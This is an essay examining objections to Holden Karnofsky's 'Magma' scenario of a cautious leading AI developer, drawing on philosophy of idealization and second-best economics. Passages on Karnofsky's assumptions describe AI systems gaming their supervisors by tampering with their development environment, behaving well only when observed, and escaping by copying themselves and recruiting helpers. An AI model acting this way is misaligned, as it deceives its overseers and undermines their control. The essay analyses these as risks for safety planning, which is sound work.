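# Objections to framing AI safety strategy around a single cautious leading developer

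## The scenario of one cautious company in the lead

The single-developer framing is a way of working out AI safety strategy by imagining a careful company, modestly ahead of its rivals, and asking what it should do. In the best-known example, from 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of essays about a fictional AI company called Magma. Other writers have since reused Magma, and at least one real company has included a similar situation in its safety policy. Critics object that the framing assumes a great deal about the company and leaves out much of what surrounds it.

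Karnofsky was writing about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. He was concerned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers never intended. Misalignment in a weak system is a defect to fix, but a misaligned system that can do most of the work of human scientists and engineers, running in a great many copies, might find a way to take control from people permanently.

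Karnofsky (2022), in *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, distinguished the alignment problem from the deployment problem. The alignment problem is how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend, and the deployment problem is how and when to build and release powerful AI while nobody can be sure how safe it is or how close other developers are to having their own. Both are hard to discuss in general terms, because an action that helps if transformative AI arrives in one way may do harm if it arrives in another. Karnofsky therefore started with a "nearcast", reasoning as though transformative AI would arrive in a world much like that of summer 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

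### What Karnofsky stipulated

Five assumptions define this nearcast, and the first concerns the company itself. In *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that he discussed only the leading company "purely for convenience" and would have said largely the same about others. He borrowed the company's name, Magma, and much of its predicament from an earlier analysis by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy.

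The scenario also assumes that transformative AI is about a year away, and that Magma's leaders have good reason to know this and have not already built it by accident. Such a situation sounded fanciful to many people in 2022 but sounds less so now. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that AI models still need people to guide and understand the work of building the next generation, but might soon be able to do it on their own.

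Magma also has a lead, meaning that it can deploy a given system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, and spend the time on safety, without much risk that a competitor deploys a comparable system in the meantime. The scenario may last longer than that, because Magma tries to stay ahead and may succeed for years. Its lead may come from having more money, better algorithms or more talented staff than its competitors. It may also exist because Magma's closest competitors are about as cautious as Magma and equally willing to wait, in which case the lead depends on their restraint.

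Amodei's estimates of leads in the real industry are smaller. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports his view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. An American front-runner's lead over China would then fall roughly in the lower half of Magma's range, and its lead over domestic rivals would be below the minimum unless they held back too. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a substantial delay for the industry. The six weeks don't measure Anthropic's lead, because the company chose that delay and it wasn't necessarily the longest one possible, but they give a sense of how generous a six-month lead is.

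The fourth assumption is that Magma trains its AI using what Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks. In the simplest version, people judge an AI system's work on a very wide range of tasks, giving a thumbs up when they approve and a thumbs down when they do not, until the system is good at behaving in ways that earn approval. Karnofsky allowed for new designs and refinements, but he kept this kind of trial and error central to training, and he assumed that researchers would still understand little of what goes on inside a trained model.

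Finally, the scenario assumes that the rest of the world has changed little. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it has not yet automated science, pushed economic growth above 30% a year or given anyone the means to overpower everyone else. Because the scenario also assumes that transformative AI is only a year away, it implies a very abrupt transition. Karnofsky named this as a key way he expected reality to differ from his scenario.

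### Action risk and inaction risk

The trouble with Magma's training method is that it rewards what looks good to the supervisor, which may be a person, software or a mix of the two. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI system that writes a computer program and also corrupts the development environment so that the program seems to perform better than it does. If the supervisor misses the tampering, the system gets a higher score and training reinforces the behaviour. Punishing the tampering that supervisors catch may not help much, because it can teach the system to misbehave only where no one will notice. For the nearcast, Karnofsky assumes that this training by default produces systems that would try to overpower human civilization, and that their good behaviour under observation would not reveal this. He says he does not mean to imply that he is confident of this.

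Magma therefore risks a catastrophe whether it acts or holds back. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes one. Magma might train a very capable set of systems, put them to work making money or curing cancer, and discover too late that they have other goals. Karnofsky thought that free access to the internet might be enough for such systems to break into computers, copy themselves and recruit human helpers. Inaction risk is the risk that someone else causes a catastrophe because Magma held back. If its leaders decide never to build anything so dangerous, another developer may build it instead, and may well be less careful.

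He derives the company's main goal from this predicament. Magma should reduce the odds that less cautious actors cause a catastrophe with misaligned AI, and it should avoid causing one itself. A company that cared only about not causing a catastrophe could stop building AI. Wanting to reduce the risk from others gives Magma a reason to keep building, and also a reason to concern itself with what everyone else does.

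Much of the work would fall to Magma's own AI, once Magma had systems it could trust:

- The systems could find and patch security flaws before hostile AI exploited them, and help companies and governments watch for signs of dangerous activity.
- They could speed up alignment research, whose results Magma could share with competitors.
- They could help governments and companies monitor one another's AI projects without giving away trade secrets, and produce demonstrations of the danger for those who doubt it.
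- In partnership with a suitable government or multilateral body, they could help to enforce rules on AI, with military applications among the possibilities.

Karnofsky says the defensive uses require Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful in aggregate as the unsafe systems that others might deploy. Because rivals keep improving, Magma must too. He acknowledges that the enforcement uses raise many concerns of their own.

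### The three phases, and the part of IAIA

Magma's one partner in the story is the International AI Agency (IAIA), a hypothetical body named after the International Atomic Energy Agency that tracks projects to build transformative AI and acts against dangerous ones. Karnofsky left open whether it would be a private nonprofit, a treaty-backed agency or something in between. A nonprofit would need companies' permission to monitor them, while a regulator could do so by law. In either case, he imagined that IAIA would rely mainly on its reputation. It would have attracted the best experts, and governments would by default think they should follow its recommendations.

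The deployment analysis divides events into three phases, with boundaries that he expected to be fuzzy. In Phase 1, Magma believes it is close to transformative AI but has no system that it can trust to be both transformative and aligned, and its main task is to get one. It also tightens security to prevent theft of its models and to stop its own systems from exploiting holes in its defences. It explores deals with other companies to ease the pressure to race, which means developing AI faster, and with less safety work, than they would without rivals. Magma publishes evidence about the dangers and about which safety methods work. IAIA meanwhile monitors the companies, presses them to follow good practice and helps to spread what Magma and others learn. Both share information selectively, so a cautious developer may receive findings that a reckless one does not.

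Phase 2 begins when Magma has a powerful and reliably aligned system, while less cautious actors may still deploy dangerous ones. Magma and IAIA use aligned AI to reduce that threat, both in partnership with governments and through ordinary commerce. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma also keeps improving its capabilities so that its aligned systems stay ahead of others' potentially less safe ones. Phase 3 begins when the risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI has become very low worldwide. The remaining danger is largely that people and governments can use obedient AI to seize power.

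Karnofsky also considered what should happen if the plan fails. If it seems that, without government involvement, others will deploy unsafe systems whose harm even the best safe systems cannot contain, he thought IAIA should take drastic action with Magma's help. It might urge governments to clamp down on AI development and to back the ban with credible threats, up to military force or cyberattack. Magma and IAIA might even favour deploying a system with a real chance of causing a global catastrophe, because others would otherwise deploy something worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, because any actor is prone to believe that the world is better off if it moves first.

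Karnofsky assumes throughout that Magma and IAIA are both "good actors", meaning that they do what they can "in actuality, not just in intention" to bring about a good long-run outcome for humanity. He also assumes that each sees the other this way. A company whose leaders sincerely meant well but whose conduct then drifted under the influence of money, rivalry or poor judgment would not qualify as a good actor. Karnofsky calls this set-up relatively rosy and defends it as a way of bringing out many strategies that might be possible. He notes that the two might trust each other less, in which case Magma might keep to actions that do not need IAIA's cooperation and IAIA might come to treat Magma as an adversary.

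### Magma after 2022

The first sizeable extension of the scenario came within months, when Lifland and Siegmann (2022), in *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it’s developed*, kept Karnofsky's assumptions but proposed a more cooperative plan. Leading companies would agree in advance to deploy whichever AI turned out to be the most aligned, no matter who had built it. Lifland and Siegmann argue that a careful firm may still be unlucky with the system it builds. Suppose that it has a 10% chance of producing an AI aligned well enough to trust with the future, and a less careful firm has a 4% chance. Lifland and Siegmann calculate that, in this example, the careful firm's tests of its finished system would lower its estimate for that system below 4% more than half the time. It should then prefer to let the other firm try. So even within the scenario, the most cautious company is not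 necessarily the one that should deploy.

In a later essay, Karnofsky applied this idea in a "playbook" for reducing AI risk, with four kinds of intervention: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful, careful AI projects. He wrote that a careful company that kept up with its competitors could fund safety work and set practices for others to copy, and that a lead of several months might let it do huge amounts of automated safety research. He called helping AI companies the trickiest of the four and the one with the greatest potential for harm.

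In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, reused the name Magma in a plan addressed to a responsible developer. His Magma's only objective is to reduce extreme risks, whereas Karnofsky's is a good actor that also has a business to run, which could compete with safety.

Anthropic has included a version of this scenario in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023, which links safeguards to the capabilities of its models. An appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April of that year, contains a scenario headed "Anthropic in the lead". It applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The threshold for "highly capable" is roughly a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI research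 automated enough to dramatically speed up AI progress. In this scenario, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic (2026) has since issued versions 3.2 and 3.3, and its summaries of those updates mention no change to this promise.

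The resemblance to Magma is close, partly because Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the policy. But Karnofsky assumes in the nearcast that Magma has a lead, whereas in the policy a lead is a condition that Anthropic may or may not meet, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret the new policy as starting with weaker safeguards than the old one and adding stronger measures only if other companies adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead.

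### Scenario, forecast, recommendation, endorsement

Arguments about Magma often go wrong because one side attacks a claim the other never made. A scenario is a set of suppositions, so showing that it is improbable does not refute it, though it can still be confused, useless, or missing something that matters. Karnofsky supposed that Magma, his hypothetical company, had a lead of at least six months, without claiming that any real company would.

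A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and evidence can count for or against it. Attaching numbers to a scenario can make it look like a forecast. Lifland and Siegmann put the chance that Magma avoids a catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56% respectively, with wide ranges around both figures, but these estimates assume the scenario happens. They left the likelihood of the scenario itself for further research, and warned that any single story of this sort is unlikely to match reality and that readers will take it too seriously.

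A person can accept a conditional recommendation, such as "If a company finds itself in Magma's position, it should delay," while doubting that the position will ever arise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) opposes getting responsible companies to slow down unilaterally when others will not, and he thinks that some developers not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He stipulated that Magma could wait, but his advice to a real company in 2026 starts from a less favorable estimate of its position. The new policy also lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from what Anthropic plans to do by itself, a distinction that the old policy had blurred.

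Endorsing a real company means claiming that it closely resembles Magma, and nothing in the nearcast supports that claim about any firm. Supporting it would take evidence about the firm's leaders, its record and the pressures on it. Karnofsky wrote in his playbook that he saw no failsafe way to decide how far to trust a company's leadership. He also disclosed there that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. Readers who know this, and know where he now works, may find it hard to read Magma as a purely fictional company. That is a reason to examine any endorsement closely, but it doesn't make the reasoning inside the scenario better or worse.

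The main objections to the framing are these:

- A company is not a single decision-maker with one set of aims.
- Some employees will disagree with the leadership, and the scenario does not mention them.
- "Cautious" has no agreed meaning, and outsiders may be unable to tell which companies deserve the word.
- Investors, customers and competitors push even a careful company towards speed.
- Any developer can cast itself as Magma and use the part as a licence to race.
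- Governments have too small a role, as do agreements between companies and between countries.
- The scenario is too simple, or too unlikely, to guide real decisions.

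## What a deliberately simplified scenario can teach

Nearly all of these objections point to something that Karnofsky's scenario leaves out or gets wrong. The usual defence is that he simplified on purpose, and that nobody could work out an AI strategy without simplifying. The defence has four premises, and some are stronger than others:

- The real situation involves too many companies, governments and unknowns to consider all at once, so any analysis has to simplify.
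- One company can stand in for several, because most of the advice would be the same for each.
- Favourable assumptions bring out options that a gloomier scenario would hide.
- People who use the advice will put the missing features back before they act.

Few critics dispute the need to simplify. When Karnofsky focused on one company, Magma, "purely for convenience", he was writing about how to align AI, and most of his advice there concerns work inside a company. For instance, to judge a long program written by an AI, Magma might split it into small pieces and have people check each one, or have two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions. A company in third place would have the same reasons to do this. But no company can decide how long to delay deployment without considering how close its rivals are, and two companies can't both be six months ahead of each other. Magma is therefore a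 good stand-in for other companies on how to align AI but a poor one on when to deploy it.

Assuming that Magma and IAIA are good actors who trust each other is a sensible way to list options. Someone who started by imagining adversaries might never consider, for example, that the two could share sensitive findings about AI risk. It is a worse way to rank the options, because some of them look good only if the assumption holds. Partnership with IAIA, for instance, will look attractive in a scenario that stipulates that the agency is trustworthy.

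The premise that readers will put the missing features back is a prediction, and Karnofsky cannot control whether they do. Lifland and Siegmann's warning about how readers treat such stories is a reason to doubt that they will.

### Idealization and abstraction

The two ways to simplify a description are abstraction and idealization. An abstraction leaves out a feature without asserting anything false about it, as when a map shows the length of a road but omits the hills. An idealization is an assumption that people know to be false but make to keep their reasoning manageable, as when a map marks a hilly road as flat. *Idealization and abstraction*, a paper in the philosophy of science, likewise treats abstraction as the omission of detail.

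The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2015) relied on this distinction in *Constructivisms in Ethics*, an address she first gave in 1988. She criticized John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from the choices that imaginary people would make if they did not know their own place in society. O'Neill accepted that principles have to be abstract, but objected that Rawls also idealized, by assuming that people are more independent of one another than any human being is. She thought that principles derived this way may not apply to any significant part of real life, may covertly favour people who resemble the ideal, and tend to ignore how vulnerable real people are. Someone who depends on another person may be unable to refuse an arrangement, so their agreement to it shows little.

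Karnofsky's scenario uses both abstraction and idealization. It doesn't mention Magma's employees, which is an abstraction because it implies nothing about whether they agree with their leaders. The assumption that Magma is a good actor is an idealization when applied to any company that isn't one. The assumption that Magma leads by at least six months is also an idealization when applied to a company whose closest rival is three months behind.

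An abstraction can become an idealization without anyone noticing. If a cyclist plans a day's ride from a map that doesn't show hills, using her usual speed on level ground, she has assumed that there are no hills. Similarly, a plan for Magma to delay deployment by a year depends on the engineers, the board and the investors going along with it, and anyone who leaves them out of the plan has assumed that they will. Whether an omission is harmless therefore depends on what someone concludes from the scenario.

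Some idealization may be unavoidable. In a commentary on O'Neill's address, Connie Rosati doubted that O'Neill had found a convincing alternative to Rawls and thought the difficulties with O'Neill's proposal partly vindicated Rawls's approach. Similarly, a version of Magma that left the company's character entirely open could not support much advice about whether Magma should stay ahead of its competitors, because the answer depends on what Magma would do with its advantage.

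### A temporary simplification or a minimal model

Philosophers of science have long discussed when it is legitimate to reason from false assumptions. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes idealization as the deliberate introduction of distortion into a theory and distinguishes three practices. Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve, with the expectation that someone will remove the distortion later. A physicist might first calculate how a pendulum swings without friction and then add friction. Minimalist idealization keeps only the few causes that make a real difference to the outcome, with no intention of adding the rest. In multiple-models idealization, researchers use several contradictory models because each is useful for a different purpose, as weather forecasters do.

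Karnofsky's phrase "purely for convenience" suggests a Galilean idealization. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the philosopher Ernan McMullin's condition that scientists must be able, at least in principle, to replace such idealizations as their science progresses. This has partly happened with Magma. Lifland and Siegmann added a second company, and Anthropic's policy does not assume a lead, but nobody has restored all the missing features at once.

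In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers have set an unrealistically high standard for removing idealizations, and that several weaker procedures can also justify drawing conclusions about the world from an idealized model. If they are right, Karnofsky's defenders don't have to produce a fully realistic Magma. However, their examples come from physics, where a researcher can often calculate how large an error a false assumption introduces, whereas no equation gives the error from ignoring a company's investors.

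Magma can also be read as a minimal model of the conflict between action risk and inaction risk, and a minimal model has to pass a different test. Some philosophers discussed in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* hold that an idealization is harmless if replacing it with the truth would make little difference to the model's predictions. On their view, a biologist can explain a trait with a model that includes only natural selection, provided that migration and random genetic drift had little effect on the trait.

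By this standard, Magma is a good model of the dilemma, because a company in its position faces the same conflict whether it has 50 employees or 5,000, and whether or not its investors are patient. Magma is a weaker model of how to resolve the dilemma, because the right course can change with the length of the lead and the character of the company. A critic can therefore accept that the dilemma is real and still reject most of the plan.

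### The objection from non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about theories of justice. An ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and uses it as a target or a standard. In 2005 the philosopher Charles Mills objected that such theories typically describe people as equal and interchangeable, with unrealistic abilities, and cover little of the oppression that has taken place. He thought this served the interests of people who benefit from existing injustice. A critic of the single-developer framing can similarly argue that if Karnofsky stipulates that the leading company is good, his scenario can't be used to study the harm a leading company might do, and that leading companies have an interest in keeping that subject out of view.

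*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) applies this criticism to computer science. Researchers who want fair algorithms often begin with an ideal, such as accepting men and women at the same rate, then measure how far an algorithm departs from it and adjust the algorithm to close the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton object that the ideal may overlook some injustices and obscure the causes of others, and that it gives too little guidance about which gaps to close and how. They add that it leaves unclear who is responsible for acting when others neglect their duties, because ideal theories usually assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires.

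An experiment with real graduate admissions data from a computer science programme shows how closing a gap can backfire. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without considering gender directly. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalising those in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. The overall numbers matched the ideal, but women who had applied to work in machine learning were worse off.

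Fazelpour and Lipton also warn that companies can use a fairness measure to deflect criticism. One of their examples is Pymetrics, a hiring platform that relied on one such measure to describe its system as proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias. An AI company could similarly adopt the most visible parts of Magma's conduct, such as publishing safety research, and present them as proof that it is the careful one.

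How much of this applies to Karnofsky depends on what makes a theory "ideal". In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, Laura Valentini separates three questions that philosophers had tended to conflate: whether a theory assumes that people fully comply with their duties, whether it is utopian or realistic, and whether it describes a final goal or the transition towards one. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't assume full compliance, since the danger comes largely from careless developers, and it mostly concerns a transition. It is also fairly realistic about the world around Magma, and idealizes only Magma itself and IAIA.

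The complaint that ideal theories ignore other people's bad behaviour is therefore weak against the Magma scenario, but the complaint that they overlook some sources of harm is stronger. Readers can learn a great deal from the scenario about how a good company should respond to reckless ones, but very little about how a company that began with good intentions might become reckless itself. A defender of Karnofsky can fairly reply that a reader who assumes a real company is good is the one making the mistake, but that reply does nothing to correct it.

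Fazelpour and Lipton still see a use for ideals. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they recommend treating an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a known problem, and revising it if it doesn't work. On this view, "a careful company should delay deployment until its tests are reassuring" is a proposal to check against what delays achieve in practice.

### When part of the ideal is out of reach

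A real company that can't have everything Magma has may not do best by imitating Magma as closely as it can. Economists have had a reason to doubt this kind of imitation since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. They considered the conditions for an efficient economy, in which no change could benefit one person without harming another, and proved that when one of these conditions remains unmet, the best available outcome does not necessarily meet as many of the others as possible.

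Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the principle with a cook who plans to make a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. She would do better to buy a cake or make something else than to follow the rest of the recipe. Gradoz also quotes Lancaster's recollection of an example with three industries, of which one is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly whose price the government regulates. In an ideal economy, each price would equal the cost of producing one more unit. But Lancaster found that while the unchangeable monopoly overcharges, the government should generally set the regulated price above that cost too. Otherwise the regulated product would be too cheap relative to the other monopoly's, and people would buy too much of it.

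There may be no simple rule for how to adjust. Lipsey (2007) recalled the case of a small country that makes one product and imports two others in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*. If the tax on one import is fixed, the best tax on the other may be higher, lower, or even a subsidy, depending on which products people tend to consume together.

An economist might assume that there are no monopolies and derive from this and other assumptions that prices should equal costs. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem concerns what to do when one such derived condition is unmet, whatever the reason. Philosophers often cite it as if it showed that ideal advice no longer holds once any of the assumptions behind that advice fails. Wiens (2015) argues in *Assessing Ideal Theories* that this is a misreading, because it would take a separate argument to show that all the derived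 conditions lapse whenever an assumption is false.

Magma's lead and good character are assumptions, while the safety delay, the monitoring by IAIA and the publication of evidence about danger are parts of the plan that Karnofsky derived. A critic can't refute the plan merely by observing that a real company has no lead and citing Lipsey and Lancaster. Their theorem is more relevant if part of the plan fails. If IAIA did not exist and nobody monitored careless developers, evidence that Magma published about dangerous capabilities might do more to show those developers what is possible than to restrain them. Publishing might still be right, but showing that it would help in a world with IAIA isn't enough to establish that.

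Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, stresses that the theorem is about optimization in general, so it can apply outside economics, but only if the options involve quantities that trade off against one another and a small change in any quantity makes only a small difference to the value of the result. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the proof is about the ratios between these quantities, and that it doesn't apply if their contributions to the result are separable, meaning roughly that the value of one doesn't depend on the level of another. Lipsey accepted the exception for separable parts of an economy but knew of few, if any, demonstrated cases. Some parts of Magma's plan do seem nearly separable, such as fixing a flaw in the company's computer security, which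 is useful whether or not IAIA exists.

Schwarz gives a simple case in which it is wrong to get as close as possible to an ideal amount. If the ideal amount is 7 but only amounts below 6 are achievable, the best achievable amount may still be 2. Likewise, the best achievable safety delay may not be the one closest to the ideal length.

### An invented example

In this scenario, Magma has a powerful AI system and must decide how long to spend on safety work before deploying it. The percentages below, which are invented, give the chance that either Magma's AI or a rival's causes a catastrophe.

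| Length of delay | Magma has a long lead | A rival is three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| 3 months | 12% | 12% |
| 12 months | 5% | 25% |

With a long lead, more delay is always better in this example, because Magma finds and fixes more problems while no rival deploys a comparable system. A 12-month delay reduces the risk to 5%.

With a rival three months behind, Magma can still use that time to reduce the risk to 12%. If it waits the full year, the rival deploys a less carefully tested system nine months before Magma does. Suppose the rival's deployment adds 20 percentage points to the 5% risk from Magma's own system, for a total of 25%. That is worse than if Magma had not delayed at all. A company that learned from the scenario that 12 months was ideal, and tried to get as close to that as possible, would beyond some point increase the risk with each extra month.

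This result comes from changing one assumption, the length of the lead, and from the invented numbers. Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem doesn't prove it. But in both cases it is tempting to approximate the ideal, and the remedy is to compare the options that are actually available. The general advice to use a lead for safety work still holds after the change, but the advice to wait 12 months does not. If the rival also agreed to wait for a year, the longer delay could become the better choice again.

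Magma might not know how large its lead is. If it thought there was a 65% chance that the lead was long and a 35% chance that the rival was three months behind, a 12-month delay would carry an average risk of 12%, the same as a 3-month delay. It would need to be more than 65% confident of a long lead to justify the longer delay. The threshold would change with different numbers, but the example shows why believing that it is probably well ahead isn't enough to justify a company's choice of a longer delay.

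### Relaxing one assumption at a time

The invented example suggests a general test for advice from a simplified scenario, which is to replace one assumption with a more realistic one and keep the others fixed. The advice may then stay the same, change in degree or reverse. If it stays the same, the objection to that assumption has little practical force, however unrealistic the assumption is. If it reverses, calling the scenario a deliberate simplification doesn't justify the advice.

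Relaxing assumptions one at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. Lipsey similarly criticized economists who recommend removing one market distortion without considering any others, since this is certain to help only in an imaginary world with a single distortion. For Magma, a short lead might justify a shorter delay, and leaders who care about profit might need closer supervision. If Magma has both a short lead and such leaders, the leaders have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are, so that a short delay looks justified when it isn't. Where two assumptions seem likely to interact in this way, relaxing both at once is worthwhile.

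Much of Magma's security work would be useful even without the scenario's simplifying assumptions. Karnofsky advises the company to look for weaknesses that a misaligned AI system could exploit, including flaws in its software and opportunities to manipulate its staff. Fixing them limits the damage if some of Magma's systems are misaligned, and prevents training from rewarding those systems for exploiting the weaknesses. These benefits don't depend on a long lead or on IAIA, and a company with worse motives than Magma's would need the protection at least as much. A company with a short lead might have to fix the most serious flaws first, but the work would still be worth doing.

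Karnofsky's advice on testing also applies outside the scenario. He wants Magma to keep checking whether its alignment methods are working, and a company in almost any position needs to know that before it decides what to deploy. His advice on alarming results is less certain to carry over. If Magma finds a serious threat, he wants it to use the evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere, but whether that succeeds depends on whether governments and competitors listen.

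Other advice depends more on the scenario's assumptions. Karnofsky suggests that Magma might train some AI systems to be less capable and therefore less dangerous, such as systems that don't plan many steps ahead. He acknowledges that they would also be less useful. A company with a rival close behind would find that harder to accept than one with a year to spare.

The advice to stay ahead of competitors depends heavily on the good character of Magma's leaders. In Karnofsky's scenario, a stronger Magma gives careful people more powerful tools for containing dangerous AI. If Magma's leaders might use those tools to take power for themselves, a larger lead could increase the danger.

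## Planning for a scenario that may not occur

A hospital keeps a generator because its managers have judged that a power cut is possible, that patients could die without electricity, and that the generator costs little and does no harm on ordinary days. This is a conditional plan, meaning a plan for what to do if a stated scenario occurs, and making one doesn't require predicting that the scenario will occur. Karnofsky's advice to Magma is also a conditional plan, but the probability of its scenario, its benefits and its side effects are all much harder to estimate than those of the hospital's plan.

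### What a conditional plan is worth

If the aim is to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, the value of a plan in percentage points of risk is roughly:

Value = p × B + (1 − p) × (C − H) − K

Here p is the probability that the scenario occurs. B is how much the plan would then lower the risk, compared with what people would have done without it. C, the carry-over, is the benefit of the same planning in other scenarios, and H is any risk it adds in them. K is what people give up to plan, which in a small field is mostly the good they could have done with their time.

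Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of occurring, and planning for it would cut the risk by 5 percentage points if it did. In the other 90% of cases, the planning would cut the risk by 0.3 points but also add 1 point, perhaps because developers cite the scenario as a reason to move faster. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the resources planning would take.

| Part of the value | Calculation | Points |
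|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the scenario occurs | 10% × 5 | +0.50 |
| Carry-over to other scenarios | 90% × 0.3 | +0.27 |
| Harm in other scenarios | 90% × 1 | −0.90 |
| Total | | −0.13 |

Without the harm, the plan would be worth 0.77 points. The harm is a fifth as large as the benefit but applies nine times as often, so it outweighs the benefit. With the same benefits and harms, the plan would be worth having only if the scenario were more than about 12% likely.

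The benefit may be smaller than 5 points. Lifland reached his 25% estimate of Magma's chance of avoiding catastrophe by adding the probabilities of several routes to success, including a 10% chance of an unforeseen theoretical insight and a 5% chance that an inelegant patchwork of methods would work. He thought a few months of full-time work on the question might move his estimate to anywhere between 10% and 50%. Siegmann's estimate was higher, at 56% (with a range of 42% to 78%), partly because Siegmann saw a 10% to 60% chance that the AI would do what its makers intended even without months of alignment work.

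Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much the chance of success would fall if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland's estimate was about 3% of its value, and Siegmann's was about 0.4%. Applied to their estimates for Magma, those are losses of roughly 0.75 and 0.2 percentage points. If so much effort makes so little difference, a plan that cut the risk by 5 points would be remarkable, although a better plan differs from more people and Lifland called his figure very rough. With a benefit of 0.75 points instead of 5, the scenario would contribute less than 0.1 points to the total in the invented example, and most of the plan's value would come from carry-over.

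### Karnofsky's case for nearcasting

Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. The first of his three main reasons for writing one anyway was that it gives planners a starting point. He compared it to an election "nowcast", which estimates who would win if people voted today. That is easier than predicting the eventual winner. Similarly, someone who has worked out what to do if transformative AI arrives soon can then ask what would be different if it arrived later. This is an argument that much of the original planning would still apply in the later scenario.

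He also thought that the stakes were highest in the cases a nearcast describes. If transformative AI arrives soon, the world will probably still look much as it does now, and people will have little time to react. Planning ahead is especially valuable in that case, because people can do little of it once events are under way. This is a reason to think the plan would be more useful if the scenario occurs, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely. Someone who expects transformative AI to take decades can accept this argument and still think the plan has little value overall.

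Finally, Karnofsky hoped that people would learn by repeating the exercise periodically and seeing how the conclusions changed. He claimed only that this feedback would be better than most of what AI strategists have. People who repeat a nearcast learn which of their assumptions have gone out of date, but they don't learn whether their advice would have worked, whereas an election forecaster learns within weeks whether a forecast was right.

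His main reservation was that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. Most of humanity's impressive knowledge came from observation and experiment, and he expected nearcasts to be far less trustworthy than good natural science. He answered that the evidence against such reasoning is not all that strong, and that past futurists neglected practices that forecasters now recommend, such as attaching probabilities to predictions. He added that some features of the future are easier to predict than others. Scientists can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades, but not whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. By this standard, it is easier to predict that some careful company will have to choose between acting and waiting than that it will have 6 to 24 months to spare.

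### Evidence on scenario planning

Businesses have planned with scenarios for decades, and the oil company Shell is the usual success story. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) recounts that Shell's planners in the early 1970s prepared scenarios ranging from growth without any crisis to supply restrictions by oil-producing countries. The company's leaders had therefore already thought through a disruption when the 1973 embargo began. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a scenario about a deregulated global market persuaded managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. Such anecdotes are weak evidence that scenario planning works, because people rarely tell stories about companies that prepared for crises that didn't happen.

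Few experiments have tested how scenarios affect judgment, and their results conflict. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on the kind of judgment managers make, all with students as subjects. After using scenarios, business students in one experiment became less sure of their estimates, while psychology students in another became more sure.

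Phadnis and his colleagues worked with freight transport experts who were advising American agencies on real investments, such as roads, railways and ports, over the next 30 years. Each expert gave an opinion on every investment before seeing any scenario. The experts then spent a morning on one scenario and gave their opinions again. In the afternoon they discussed how the investments would fare in all the scenarios and gave their opinions a third time.

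Studying a single scenario swayed the experts. At one port, 71% of judgments changed after the morning session. When experts changed their minds about an investment that suited their own scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. When the investment would have been wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it. Seeing all the scenarios left the experts' average confidence almost unchanged, at about 81%. It did seem to make experts at a federal agency more interested in keeping their options open, as the share of their recommendations favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%. The studies had no control group, and they measured the experts' opinions rather than whether the investments turned out well.

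Evidence that scenarios make predictions more accurate is also weak. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of research in that field, describes the benefits in experiments as "only circumstantial". It also cites a study in which people who saw a second, opposing scenario became more confident in their first predictions, rather than less as a planner would hope. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and still wanted more research.

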